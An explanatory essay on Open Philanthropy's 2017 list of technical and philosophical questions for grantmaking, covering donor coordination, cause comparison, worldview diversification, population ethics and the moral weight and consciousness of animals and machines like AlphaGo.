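# Open Philanthropy's 2017 list of technical and philosophical questions that might affect its grantmaking

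## What the 2017 post asked, and why

Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project published *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* on 2 March 2017. The Project advised two very rich donors on their giving, and the post lists open questions whose answers could change where the money went. Muehlhauser wrote it mainly for researchers and warned other readers that it might be obscure. He asked readers to send useful literature or suggest work the Project could support.

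The Project grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend evidence-backed charities to donors of all sizes. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, traces it to 2011, when GiveWell opened GiveWell Labs, a research arm that could consider any kind of giving in any sector. GiveWell Labs partnered with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and was still part of GiveWell when Muehlhauser's post appeared. It became a separate organisation on 1 June 2017. According to the EA Forum's *Coefficient Giving* entry, it dropped "Project" from its name around December 2019. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

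Most charities can ignore the questions on Muehlhauser's list. A malaria charity, for example, can do excellent work without an opinion on whether hens suffer. Even large funders mostly avoid the problem because, as Open Philanthropy observes in the introduction to its approach, many of them choose their causes out of personal passion and become analytical only afterwards. Open Philanthropy tried to choose the causes themselves analytically. By March 2017 it was recommending grants in criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and risks from advanced AI, and money given to one could not go to the others.

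Open Philanthropy chose causes by three criteria, which Coefficient Giving (2025) still uses, and applying them raises the hard questions. Importance means how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, so someone has to decide which creatures count as individuals. Neglectedness means how little philanthropic money a cause attracts, which depends on what other donors will do. Tractability means how much further progress philanthropic money can buy. For a danger that has never occurred, estimating that means guessing at probabilities without a track record.

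### The five groups of questions

Muehlhauser listed only questions that seemed relatively neglected and that scholars with the right expertise might make progress on. He sorted them into five groups.

- The first group concerns comparisons between unlike causes. The Project wanted to compare grants by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, but its causes share no common unit. One example question is how to set a small, hard-to-measure reduction in catastrophic risk against other kinds of grant.
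- Another group is about making decisions under different kinds of uncertainty. Being 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads seems a different state from being at least 10% confident that transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) will arrive within 20 years. Muehlhauser asks whether any single set of principles gives sensible answers in all such cases. He also asks what to do about cluelessness, the lack of any adequate basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.
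- Worldview diversification was the Project's practice of putting substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, instead of staking everything on its best guess. A worldview in this sense is a set of highly debatable beliefs, moral, factual and methodological, that favours a certain kind of giving. The Project divided its money among worldviews largely by intuition, and Muehlhauser asks whether a formal or semi-formal framework would do better.
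- Under philanthropic coordination he asks, among other things, how to negotiate with a funder of similar size who would probably pay for the same project.
- The last group asks which beings are moral patients, meaning that their interests matter morally for their own sake, and what moral weight each has, meaning how much a given benefit or harm to it counts relative to the same benefit or harm to another kind of being. Which animals qualify is the obvious example. This group has no bulleted questions of its own, because Muehlhauser was saving them for a report on moral patienthood.

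The questions vary considerably in scope. "How should we think about age-weighting?" could be the subject of one paper, while the question about cluelessness could occupy a department. *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with overlapping interests, deliberately sets out broad themes rather than questions for individual papers.

Muehlhauser did not mean the list to be complete. In his first footnote, he says that many other fundamental questions could in principle affect the Project's work, and that he left them out partly because of an intuition about how much they could change decisions in practice. A topic's absence is therefore weak evidence about what the Project thought of it. Population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist, appears only in the title of a GiveWell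 post cited in another footnote. Flow-through effects, the indirect and later consequences of an act, have no heading, though the question about cluelessness partly overlaps with them. Anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer at a particular place and time, has no heading either.

### The giver's dilemma

Coordination between donors is the least philosophical of the five subjects, and GiveWell had faced it for years. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) sets out the basic case. Alice and Bob both like a charity that can use, say, $1 million more, and each is willing to give the whole sum. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she does best to give her million elsewhere. Bob is in the same position, so each has a reason to conceal plans and wait for the other to fund the charity.

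Suppose, using invented values, that filling the gap is worth 10 to Alice and 10 to Bob, that each has a second-choice charity worth 6 per million dollars, and that neither cares about the other's second choice. If Bob pays in full, Alice ends up with 16 and Bob with 10. If neither ever fills the gap and both fund their second choices, each gets 6. If each gives $500,000 to the shared charity and $500,000 to their second choice, both get 13. The total is 26 whether they split the gap or Bob pays alone, but agreeing to split it ends the contest over who pays and removes the risk that both end up with 6. GiveWell favoured this resolution because donors who expect an even split can be honest without losing out.

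Real donors may not even agree on the size of the gap. In 2014 a donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that season, while the donor preferred a ceiling of $8.3 million. If GiveWell had made full use of what it knew, it would have asked its other donors for less, and SCI would have ended with about $6.3 million, the same as without the gift. If the donor had kept quiet until the season was over, SCI would have ended with about $7.3 million. GiveWell, which admitted that it was largely improvising, set its target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. Telling GiveWell in advance had halved the effect of the gift. One reader, David Barry, suggested weighting the two outcomes by the money behind each side, which gives about $6.5 million and would have reduced the gift's effect by more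 than three quarters.

Good Ventures could bargain with one large donor, but not with the thousands of individuals who follow GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) describes three ways of responding to them. "Funging" means waiting to see what individuals give and then filling the remaining gap. Matching means giving a dollar for each dollar that individuals give. Splitting means committing in advance to a fair share of the gap and sticking to it. A fourth option, splitting first and then filling part of what is left, came up in a 2016 conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali of Pennsylvania State University. The table applies all four to an imaginary gap of $10 million, with the fair share set at half.

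| Response | Good Ventures gives | Total if individuals give $4m | Total if individuals give $1m | What another $100 from an individual adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | Whatever is missing | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| Matching | $1 per $1 | $8m | $2m | $200 |
| Splitting | $5m | $9m | $6m | $100 |
| Splitting, then filling half the remainder | $5m plus half of what is missing | $9.5m | $8m | $50 |

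Funging always fills the gap but leaves individuals no reason to give. Matching gives them the best reason to give, but it lets them decide how much Good Ventures spends and on which charity. GiveWell chose splitting for 2015. It recommended that Good Ventures cover all of the $24.9 million in needs it considered essential and about half of the wider set of good opportunities, for a total of roughly $44.4 million. It chose 50% largely because basing the share on its forecast of individual giving would have amounted to funging.

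Critics disputed both the policy and the 50% figure. Ben Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, thought the reasoning needlessly adversarial, since small donors had not begun to exploit Good Ventures, and argued that a fair share for so large a funder would be well above half. The EA Forum post *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* also doubted that 50% was the best ratio and expressed surprise that so few people had discussed it. Hoffman's point about size is hard to answer. His complaint about adversarial reasoning is weaker, judging by GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016). Ali said that people in experiments respond slowly to changed incentives but do drift towards what theory predicts, so a few years without exploitation is weak evidence that small donors would never start.

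Splitting also works less well when it is repeated. GiveWell had conceded in 2014 that a gift one year might lead Good Ventures to give less the next, though it considered the link rough and indirect. In the worst case, unfilled gaps carry over in full and Good Ventures fills half of the remaining gap every year. A $100 gift would then shrink next year's gap by $100 and Good Ventures' next grant by $50. The following two grants would shrink by $25 and $12.50, leaving the charity only $12.50 better off after three years. If needs lapse at the end of each year, the gift keeps its full effect. Most charities presumably fall somewhere in between.

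Good Ventures gave up the 2015 formula within a year. From 2016 it funded GiveWell's top charities from a budget it set with the Open Philanthropy Project, without tying the amount to the size of the charities' funding gaps. So when Muehlhauser wrote that the Project had only tentative ideas about coordination, it had already tried one and dropped it. Ali, an economist, thought splitting was defensible but had not encountered the idea before GiveWell described it. He explained that theorists who design mechanisms worry mainly about private information, while those who study coordination usually take the rules of the game as given. He knew of no work on GiveWell's problem, and Muehlhauser repeated his view that the problem deserved research.

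### The 50% ceiling

One of Muehlhauser's coordination questions was about the Project's usual practice of not providing more than half of an organisation's funding. The Project did this because a grantee that depends on one funder is fragile. (For GiveWell's own running costs, the limit on support from Good Ventures and the Project is 20%, according to GiveWell (2017).) One way to stay under the limit was to fill a grantee's funding gap only until the Project's contribution matched that of all other donors combined. Muehlhauser worried that some donors would then do best to "wait us out" and others to "front-run us".

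He was right to worry, because one rule can produce both effects. Suppose an organisation needs $2 million. If other donors have given $600,000 when the Project makes its decision, the Project adds $600,000, and the organisation is $800,000 short. Another $100,000 from a donor before the decision would have brought another $100,000 from the Project, so the rule works as matching below the halfway mark. Above that mark it works as funging. If the others have already given $1 million and one more donor gives $400,000 before the decision, the Project pays $600,000. If that donor waits, the Project pays the full $1 million, and the organisation still reaches $2 million while the donor has $400,000 left to spend. In both cases donors gain by timing their gifts around the Project's decision, and the Project then learns less about what the organisation needs.

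### Working with other funders since 2017

For several years the Project had few close partners to practise working with. *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019) announced one in November 2019. Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide about $5 million a year at first for what the foundation calls long-termist grants, which it judges by their effect on civilisation's long-run future. The foundation abandoned the plan after prosecutors charged Delo, and it never received any of his money. Tuna and Moskovitz paid for the grants he had been expected to help fund.

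Klemin (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, calls the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which began in 2024, the foundation's first major effort to partner with funders beyond Good Ventures. Twelve partners committed more than $125 million to it. When the foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. A pooled fund avoids part of the giver's dilemma because donors commit money before anyone selects the grants. They can still wait to see who else joins the fund, but once they have committed, they cannot hold back in the hope that another donor will fund a particular charity.

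Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the foundation has now committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. With sums this large, small donors might reasonably return to the old question of whether giving $100 adds anything. Reid accepts that so much money lowers the good done by the next dollar, but expects GiveWell to keep finding far more highly cost-effective opportunities than it can fund. If that is correct, the $100 still counts, because a small donation is redundant only where the large donor would have filled the gap without it.

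## Comparing causes and dividing money between worldviews

Comparing the cost-effectiveness of two charities requires a common unit for what they achieve. In 2017 GiveWell had no obvious unit even within global health, because the Against Malaria Foundation mainly saves lives, while GiveWell's other top charities mostly improve health or raise incomes. Muehlhauser writes that GiveWell asked each staff member how much extra income is as valuable as a year of healthy life, and how many healthy years are as valuable as preventing a young child's death. GiveWell used the median answers to convert income into healthy years and healthy years into lives.

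This makes the ethical judgements explicit, but the result depends on who works at GiveWell. The Open Philanthropy Project's own comparisons were rougher. It could compare a grant to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, with cash transfers by estimating how many extra dollars the think tank's work had sent to the global poor. It had no such method for comparing prison reform with AI risk, and Muehlhauser called its approach across focus areas "very intuitive and heuristic".

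### What a dollar is worth

One of Muehlhauser's questions was whether the usual arguments for the logarithmic model of income are convincing. In this model, the value of an income *y* is ln *y*, so an extra dollar adds about 1/*y*. A dollar is therefore worth 100 times as much to someone who lives on $500 a year as to someone who lives on $50,000. Muehlhauser pointed out that government spending complicates such comparisons. A campaign to close Rikers Island, New York's jail complex, might save American taxpayers money. Under the model, those savings are worth a hundredth of what the same sum would be worth to people with a hundredth of the income. But part of the federal budget pays for science, which benefits people everywhere.

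The Project had used the model to set a minimum standard for grants, its "bar". It compared grants with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty. GiveDirectly's recipients lived on about $290 a year, while the average American had more than $34,000. Berger (2019) explains in *GiveWell's top charities are (increasingly) hard to beat* that $34,000 could double one American's income for a year or, after overheads, double the incomes of about 106 recipients. A grant to benefit Americans therefore had to produce about $100 in benefits per dollar to match GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

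By 2019 this "100x" bar looked too low. GiveWell had found charities that it considered 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash, which suggested a bar of around 1,000x. Open Philanthropy looked back at 33 of its larger grants in US policy and scientific research, worth $73 million, for which staff had made rough estimates of their cost-effectiveness beforehand. All 33 passed 100x, but this was weak evidence because the old bar had helped to select them. Only eight reached 1,000x, and a single grant, to Target Malaria, accounted for more than half of the money in those eight. The estimates were probably too high as well, since programme officers usually made them for grants they already wanted to recommend. But the average weighted by dollars was slightly above 1,000x, so one or two big successes could still justify the rest.

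In *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework*, Favaloro and Berger (2021) doubled the value Open Philanthropy places on health relative to income. The foundation measures benefits in dollars given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It had valued a year of healthy life at $50,000, the same as raising 100 people's incomes by 1%, and it raised that to $100,000, or two years of income. In a survey of poor families in rural Kenya and Ghana, respondents had valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Life satisfaction data suggested about 4 years, and GiveWell's weights implied 1.6. The foundation acknowledged that any choice seemed fairly arbitrary.

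It also adopted GiveWell's way of counting deaths, which treats a young child's death from malaria as a loss of about 51 healthy years, rather than the 68 that Kenyan life tables would give. Preventing such a death therefore became only about 1.5 times as valuable as before. The bar stayed at roughly 1,000x in the new units, which in practice lowered it by about 20% for the kind of work GiveWell recommends. Open Philanthropy (2021) then announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year, up from $100 million in 2020.

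Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, points out that in practice the framework compares only two outcomes, higher incomes and extra years of life. It does not cover farm animals or the far future, for which the foundation relied on worldview diversification.

### The case for not backing the best guess

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had set out its reasons for dividing money between worldviews, starting with the case against doing so. It compared GiveWell's estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of one year of life for about $100 with its own estimate that campaigns to make companies stop using eggs from caged hens could spare more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 hen-years. The campaigns would then be 10,000 times as cost-effective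 for a funder who values hens and humans equally, and 100 times as cost-effective for one who values humans 100 times as much. A funder who thinks hens do not matter would find the campaigns worthless. Very few opinions about hens make the two options roughly equal, so one is probably far better than the other. On this argument, a funder who wants to do the most expected good should back a single worldview, though not necessarily the most likely one. If a worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right can be enough. A foundation also has less reason than an investor to diversify, since it does not go bankrupt when a grant achieves nothing.

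The foundation countered that returns diminish. It guessed that in many causes, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, spending one unit of money on each achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending all ten on the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10.

The calculation works only for worldviews of similar value, as the foundation acknowledged. On the same assumptions, an even split is no longer the better choice once the best worldview is nine times as good as the rest. The hen campaigns were assumed to be either 100 to 10,000 times better than malaria nets or worthless, so diminishing returns alone cannot justify splitting money evenly between them.

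Another argument works without a common scale. Behind a "veil of ignorance", before they know which of them will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will put some into everyone else's causes. If ten times the money does only twice the good, a rich person who keeps a tenth for a favourite cause still achieves half as much there as the full sum would have, while everyone else gains a great deal.

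### Chickens, humans and the choice of unit

Karnofsky's update of January 2018 went some way towards the framework that Muehlhauser had asked for. In it, Open Philanthropy distinguishes three worldviews:

- The long-termist worldview puts civilisation's long-run future first.
- The near-termist, human-centric worldview looks at benefits within roughly 50 years and gives animals no weight.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview covers the same period but counts most of the fish, birds and mammals that grants could help at 1% of a human or more.

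Long-termists can also disagree about animals, but Karnofsky thought that much the same grants would suit both sides.

What he called the "default approach" puts every grant on one scale. Suppose a funder thinks a chicken is equally likely to count 1% as much as a human or not at all. The chicken's expected weight is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%. Suppose also that a dollar spent on cage-free reforms improves 1,000 chicken-years, while GiveWell's charities need $500 to improve one human year by the same amount. The dollar spent on reforms then does as much good as improving 5 human years, while a dollar given to GiveWell's charities improves 0.002 human years, so the reforms are 2,500 times as cost-effective.

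A funder might then get a rare chance to improve 2 million human years for $1 million, perhaps through a treatment for a neglected disease. That is 2 human years per dollar, which is 1,000 times the usual rate but still less than the equivalent of 5 per dollar from helping chickens. If the funder has $100 million, taking the chance diverts only 1% of the money from chickens and does ten times as much for humans as the whole $100 million would at the usual rate. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it. The intuition is not decisive, though, because someone who believes in the 0.5% weight would be giving up the equivalent of 5 million human years to gain 2 million, and might attribute the intuition to favouritism towards our own species.

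A more serious weakness of the 0.5% figure is that it takes a human life as the fixed unit. If the unit is a chicken's life instead, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number, say a billion, on the other. At even odds, the average is about 500 million. With $500, GiveWell's charities improve one human year, now worth about 500 million chicken-years, while cage-free reforms improve 500,000 chicken-years. GiveWell's charities are now about 1,000 times as cost-effective, although neither the facts nor the odds have changed. The result changes because the average of a set of ratios is not the inverse of the average of their inverses. Karnofsky preferred the human unit because it implies that more is at stake in the world on the animal-inclusive view, but he had no principle that settled the choice.

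He also thought the default approach begged the question. Some people disregard chickens because they distrust explicit estimates made on almost no evidence (the foundation had not published even rough weights in its own report on moral patienthood). Handling their doubt with another estimate of the same kind assumes they are wrong. The same applies to people who distrust speculation about the far future.

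### Buckets and fairness agreements

The alternative was to divide the money into buckets, one for each worldview, and spend each bucket by that worldview's own standard. An equal division would be the simplest, but Karnofsky called it "blunt and unprincipled" and suggested several adjustments.

Worldviews should get more money if they are more plausible or have more at stake. If worldview A has a probability of 80% and worldview B 20%, but B's opportunities would be 1,000 times as good if B were correct, B should get more than a fifth of the money. Karnofsky did not want to give B nearly everything, as the default approach would. He conceded in a footnote that this adjustment brings back some of the comparison between worldviews that the buckets were meant to avoid, and he expected a compromise.

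The foundation could also treat each worldview as a person with a budget who can make deals with the others. Long-termists and near-termists might agree that the long-termist budget grows if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse within a century turns out to be above one level, and shrinks if it is below another. Each side would then get more money when that money is especially useful to it. Under a "fairness agreement", the foundation asks what deal the two sides would have made before anyone had studied the risks, and then honours it. If catastrophic risks turn out to be larger or easier to reduce than people would have expected, long-termist work gets more money.

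Nobody wrote down those expectations, so someone who already knows the results has to reconstruct what an uninformed person would have predicted. People who work on catastrophic risks may well remember having expected less. Karnofsky said the foundation was "quite unsettled" about how to identify such agreements.

Karnofsky did not use a formula to reach the update's numbers. He expected to recommend at least 50% of all available capital for long-termist giving. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which helps people in need without relying on exotic or speculative claims. In practice, this meant GiveWell's recommendations. He thought less than 1% would clearly be too little for this category and more than 50% too much. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year, largely for practical reasons such as building expertise. Farm animal welfare would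 get a substantial but unspecified share. The funders of Good Ventures would have the final say. For 2017, this method resulted in $75 million for GiveWell's top charities.

### Future people

Karnofsky planned to give the largest share of money to long-termism, though he doubted its moral premise. As he defined it, long-termism includes the population ethics claim that creating a person with a very good life, who would otherwise never exist, is worth at least 1% as much as giving a very good life to someone who would otherwise have a poor one. Even at a 1% weight, if preventing extinction allowed 1,000 trillion people to live, they would count as 10 trillion people, over 1,000 times the number alive today.

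Karnofsky's intuitions favoured people who will exist whatever we do. Still, he thought there was a more than 10% chance he would come to believe that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a count of present lives suggests. Even a 10% chance of that makes its expected value 100 billion times higher, so comparing all causes on a single scale would send almost all the money to long-termism. Dividing the money into buckets limited long-termism's share to somewhat over half. He also thought that opportunities to improve the long run were unusually good, especially if the foundation was right about transformative AI, and that other philanthropists neglected them. Some people are long-termists without accepting the premise, for instance because they want to prevent a vast future full of suffering, but he considered that a much narrower target than preventing extinction.

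He promised a review of the literature on population ethics and an analysis of how large the future might be. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy still had not settled how population ethics should affect the value it places on preventing a death.

Estimates of the size of the future depend partly on anthropic reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation, discussed this in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). Suppose that humanity either dies out soon, after about 100 billion people have lived, or lasts until there have been 1,000 trillion. In the long future, only one person in 10,000 is among the first 100 billion. According to the "doomsday argument", someone who initially considers the two futures equally likely, and then learns that they are among the first 100 billion, should conclude that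 the short future is 10,000 times more likely.

Accepting the doomsday argument would greatly reduce the stakes for long-termists. At even odds, the expected number of future people is about 500 trillion. After the doomsday argument, it is about 1,000 trillion divided by 10,000, or 100 billion. A bigger possible future would not raise this figure, because the odds against it would grow just as fast. The expected number of future people would still be over ten times today's population, down from tens of thousands of times.

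A thought experiment in the notes to a rebroadcast of the interview supports the opposite conclusion. God flips a coin and makes ten numbered boxes if it lands heads, or ten billion if it lands tails, each with a person inside. If you wake up in a box, tails seems the better bet, since a billion times as many people would wake up under tails. Suppose you then see that your box is number 3. The chance of that was one in ten under heads and one in ten billion under tails, which favours heads by a billion to one. The two updates cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely again. The doomsday argument fails in the same way only if merely existing is evidence that many people exist, and philosophers disagree about that.

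### Objections to separate buckets

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that separate buckets put inconsistent relative values on the same outcomes, so the funder misses changes that every worldview would favor. Suppose, using figures like Karnofsky's, that $500 always improves one year of human life, while $1 improves 1,000 chicken-years this year but only 100 next year. Both buckets would then do more good if the human bucket lent the animal bucket $1 million now and got $2 million back next year.

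| | This year | Next year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human years improved | −2,000 | +4,000 | +2,000 |
| Chicken-years improved | +1 billion | −200 million | +800 million |

Both worldviews gain by their own standards, so a funder cannot dismiss the loss by saying that chickens and humans are incommensurable. Sempere thought Open Philanthropy had probably made this mistake, because its 2018 framework dropped the single benchmark for all grants and compared each grant with the last dollar spent in its own bucket. Karnofsky's framework did allow trades between buckets. Sempere accepted that trading could repair the flaw but regarded it as a hack. Finding the trades also requires forecasts and comparisons across causes, which the foundation found hard.

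Another criticism is that some causes should not have a bucket at all. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* argues that the foundation's grants for criminal justice and land use reform were much less effective in expectation than its grants for animals and catastrophic risks. The 2019 review of 33 grants gives this some support, at least when the comparison is with GiveWell's charities. Open Philanthropy replied that such work helps it learn, gives it a track record outsiders can check, and keeps staff available in case its views change. These are good reasons for modest programmes, but they weaken as budgets grow.

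The division of money also depends on how a funder draws the boundaries between worldviews. If Karnofsky's three worldviews received equal shares, long-termism would get a third of the money. If he had counted human-centric and animal-inclusive long-termism separately, they would have received half between them. Dividing the money by probability avoids this problem, because splitting a worldview also splits its probability, but the division then depends on probabilities that are guesses.

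### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The foundation changed how it divides worldviews when it became Coefficient Giving. *Worldview Diversification*, which Klemin announced in the newsletter on the new name, lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The main argument has also changed. The 2016 post began with expected value, whereas the new explainer relies most on the claim that worldviews often share no scale. Coefficient Giving admits that this claim is controversial. It generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula, and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard.

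Within global health and wellbeing, by contrast, Coefficient Giving applies one bar to everything. According to its *Cost-Effectiveness*, a cheap scanner for lead in paint passed easily, with an expected 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, or about 6,500x. Even here the comparisons are fragile. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving reports that its researchers and GiveWell's assessed a sample of each other's grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own roughly three times as highly as GiveWell did. It compromised between the two ratings and also revised its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health. Together these changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better.

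Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) followed in July. Because the foundation expected much more money from Good Ventures and other donors, it halved its bar from about 2,000x to 1,000x, which meant it would pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life instead of $50. Karnofsky had in mind at least 10% for straightforward charity, and the $1 billion is far more than that unless total giving in 2026 reaches $10 billion. The increase came mainly from trying to make the last dollar do equal good at both organisations.

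The foundation's leaders disagree about whether diversification strengthened the case for funding GiveWell. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable form of diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, thinks the cost-effectiveness figures already account for those advantages. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, an EA Forum post, shares the writer Jack Lewars's worry that when one funder with one mindset controls so much money, a single philosophical error can affect all of it. Dividing the money into buckets within a foundation offers limited protection, since the same few people choose the worldviews and set their shares.

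Those shares are hard for outsiders to check. In its letter for 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but it does not break down its total by worldview, so the total does not show whether long-termist work received the half that Karnofsky expected.

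## Which beings count morally, and how much

Muehlhauser's post put moral patienthood and moral weight under one heading, but they are separate questions, and the answer to either can change a grant. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, imagines a sum of money that could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. Suppose there is a 70% chance that trout are moral patients (his estimate) and that, if they are, each counts 2% as much as a human (a number made up for this example). Helping the trout is worth as much as helping 10,000 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 140 humans, so the money should go to the trout rather than the humans. If the chance is only 40%, helping the trout is worth as much as helping 80 humans, and the humans should get the money instead. They should also get it if the chance stays at 70% but the weight falls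 to 1%, which makes helping the trout worth as much as helping 70 humans.

### The 2017 report on consciousness

Muehlhauser's report covered only whether a being is a moral patient, and only one test for it, phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Muehlhauser defined the term by example. As a teenager he sometimes twisted an ankle during a game and noticed only when play stopped a few seconds later. The rush of pain he then felt was conscious, but as far as he knew, his nervous system's earlier response to the injury was not.

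He also took some disputed positions for granted: that consciousness is physical, that it depends on the kind of information processing rather than the material doing it, that some of its apparent features are illusions, and that no sharp line separates conscious creatures from the rest.

The report is about 140,000 words long, which Muehlhauser attributed to breadth rather than expertise. Because researchers disagree so much about consciousness, he hardly knew which evidence was relevant and sampled many kinds. He also interviewed specialists. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Chalmers, May 20, 2016* (2016) records his interview with the philosopher, who later commented on the draft at length.

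One way to decide which species are conscious is to pick a theory of consciousness and apply it, but Muehlhauser found no theory complete or precise enough to rely on. Another way is to list features that might indicate consciousness, such as tending a wound or recognising oneself in a mirror, and check which species have them. He drew up a table of about 40 features but left most of it blank. The difficulty is that slime moulds, which have no neurons, can solve mazes, and humans do many of the listed things unconsciously. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who froze in mid-sentence during a seizure, then drank from a cup and walked to the door, apparently without being conscious of any of it.

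Muehlhauser had also hoped to find a structure that consciousness requires, such as a cortex, so that he could rule out every animal without it. He found no convincing argument for ruling out any animal with a nervous system this way.

In the end he relied on intuition and tried to work out what was driving it. He identified four influences: how long ago a species last shared an ancestor with humans, how similar its brain is to ours, how sophisticated its behaviour seems, and how many neurons it has. He gave two probabilities for each species, one for consciousness as he had defined it and a slightly higher one for any kind of consciousness he would care about morally.

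| | Conscious, as defined by example | Conscious in a way he cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo | <5% | <5% |

Muehlhauser called these numbers "made-up" and was unsure whether anyone should act on them. Many of them partly reflect ignorance, which pulls an estimate towards 50%. He thought most experts on animal consciousness would find his figures for mammals too low, partly because they trust published studies more than he does, and partly because people who doubt that animals are conscious rarely make a career of studying the question.

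The investigation did lead to one decision, which was to look into grants for fish welfare. The Project began doing so months before the report came out, because Muehlhauser could find no good reason to think chickens much more likely to be conscious than fish, people kill far more fish, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap. These were sensible reasons to investigate but weak ones for spending heavily, and Muehlhauser accepted that a low moral weight for fish could still undermine the case.

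### AlphaGo and later machines

Under Muehlhauser's assumptions, a computer could be conscious. He gave AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a low probability of being conscious because it shares no ancestry with humans, has little resembling a human brain and was good only at Go. He could also largely trace what it was doing, and saw nothing that looked like consciousness. He did not set the probability at zero because many scholars hold views that seem to imply AlphaGo is conscious. One theory he examined seemed to him to imply that some webcams are conscious too.

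Muehlhauser's last two reasons apply poorly to the AI models of 2026, which handle many kinds of tasks and whose workings are much harder to trace. He relied above all on what people report about their own experience. Such reports are weaker evidence when they come from a model trained on human writing, because it can learn to produce them whether or not it experiences anything. He had listed then-current AI systems among the subjects he wanted to think about further.

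### From probabilities to weights

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy noted that Muehlhauser was not comfortable publishing even his roughest guesses at moral weights. He later posted some in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (2018), as a brainstorm that did not express his considered views or Open Philanthropy's.

Muehlhauser asked how much ten seconds of a trout's experience of an injury matter compared with ten seconds of a human's. The answer may depend partly on how fast each mind runs. If a hummingbird's mind runs three times as fast as ours, a minute of its pleasure might count three times as much. The unity of experience may matter too, since an animal's mind may be less of a single whole than a human's. Intensity could matter enormously. Muehlhauser guessed that he would accept about ten seconds of the worst pain he had ever felt to avoid two months of the mildest discomfort,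 which makes the pain roughly 500,000 times as bad per second.

He set a human's moral weight at 1 and, assuming that each animal is a moral patient, suggested plausible ranges of 0.0005 to 3.5 for pigs, 0.00005 to 10 for chickens and 0.000001 to 20 for fruit flies. The ranges widen as the animals get simpler. Simple brains may produce only faint experiences, but small animals may have faster minds and may have nothing to distract them from pain.

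These ranges matter far more than the probabilities. Raising Muehlhauser's 80% probability for chickens to certainty would make them only 1.25 times as important, while the top of his range for their weight is 200,000 times the bottom. Averaging over such a wide range is risky. If the chicken figures follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an 80% chance of falling inside the range, the median estimate is that a chicken counts about 2% as much as a human. But the mean, which an expected value calculation would use, is that one chicken counts as much as about 1,900 humans. Muehlhauser warned against just multiplying such numbers, because the result also depends on which species serves as the unit, a problem Karnofsky had encountered with chickens.

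### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to replace such guesses with evidence about animals' abilities. It launched its Moral Weight Project in May 2021, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. The project estimates welfare ranges, meaning the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given moment, relative to the same difference in humans.

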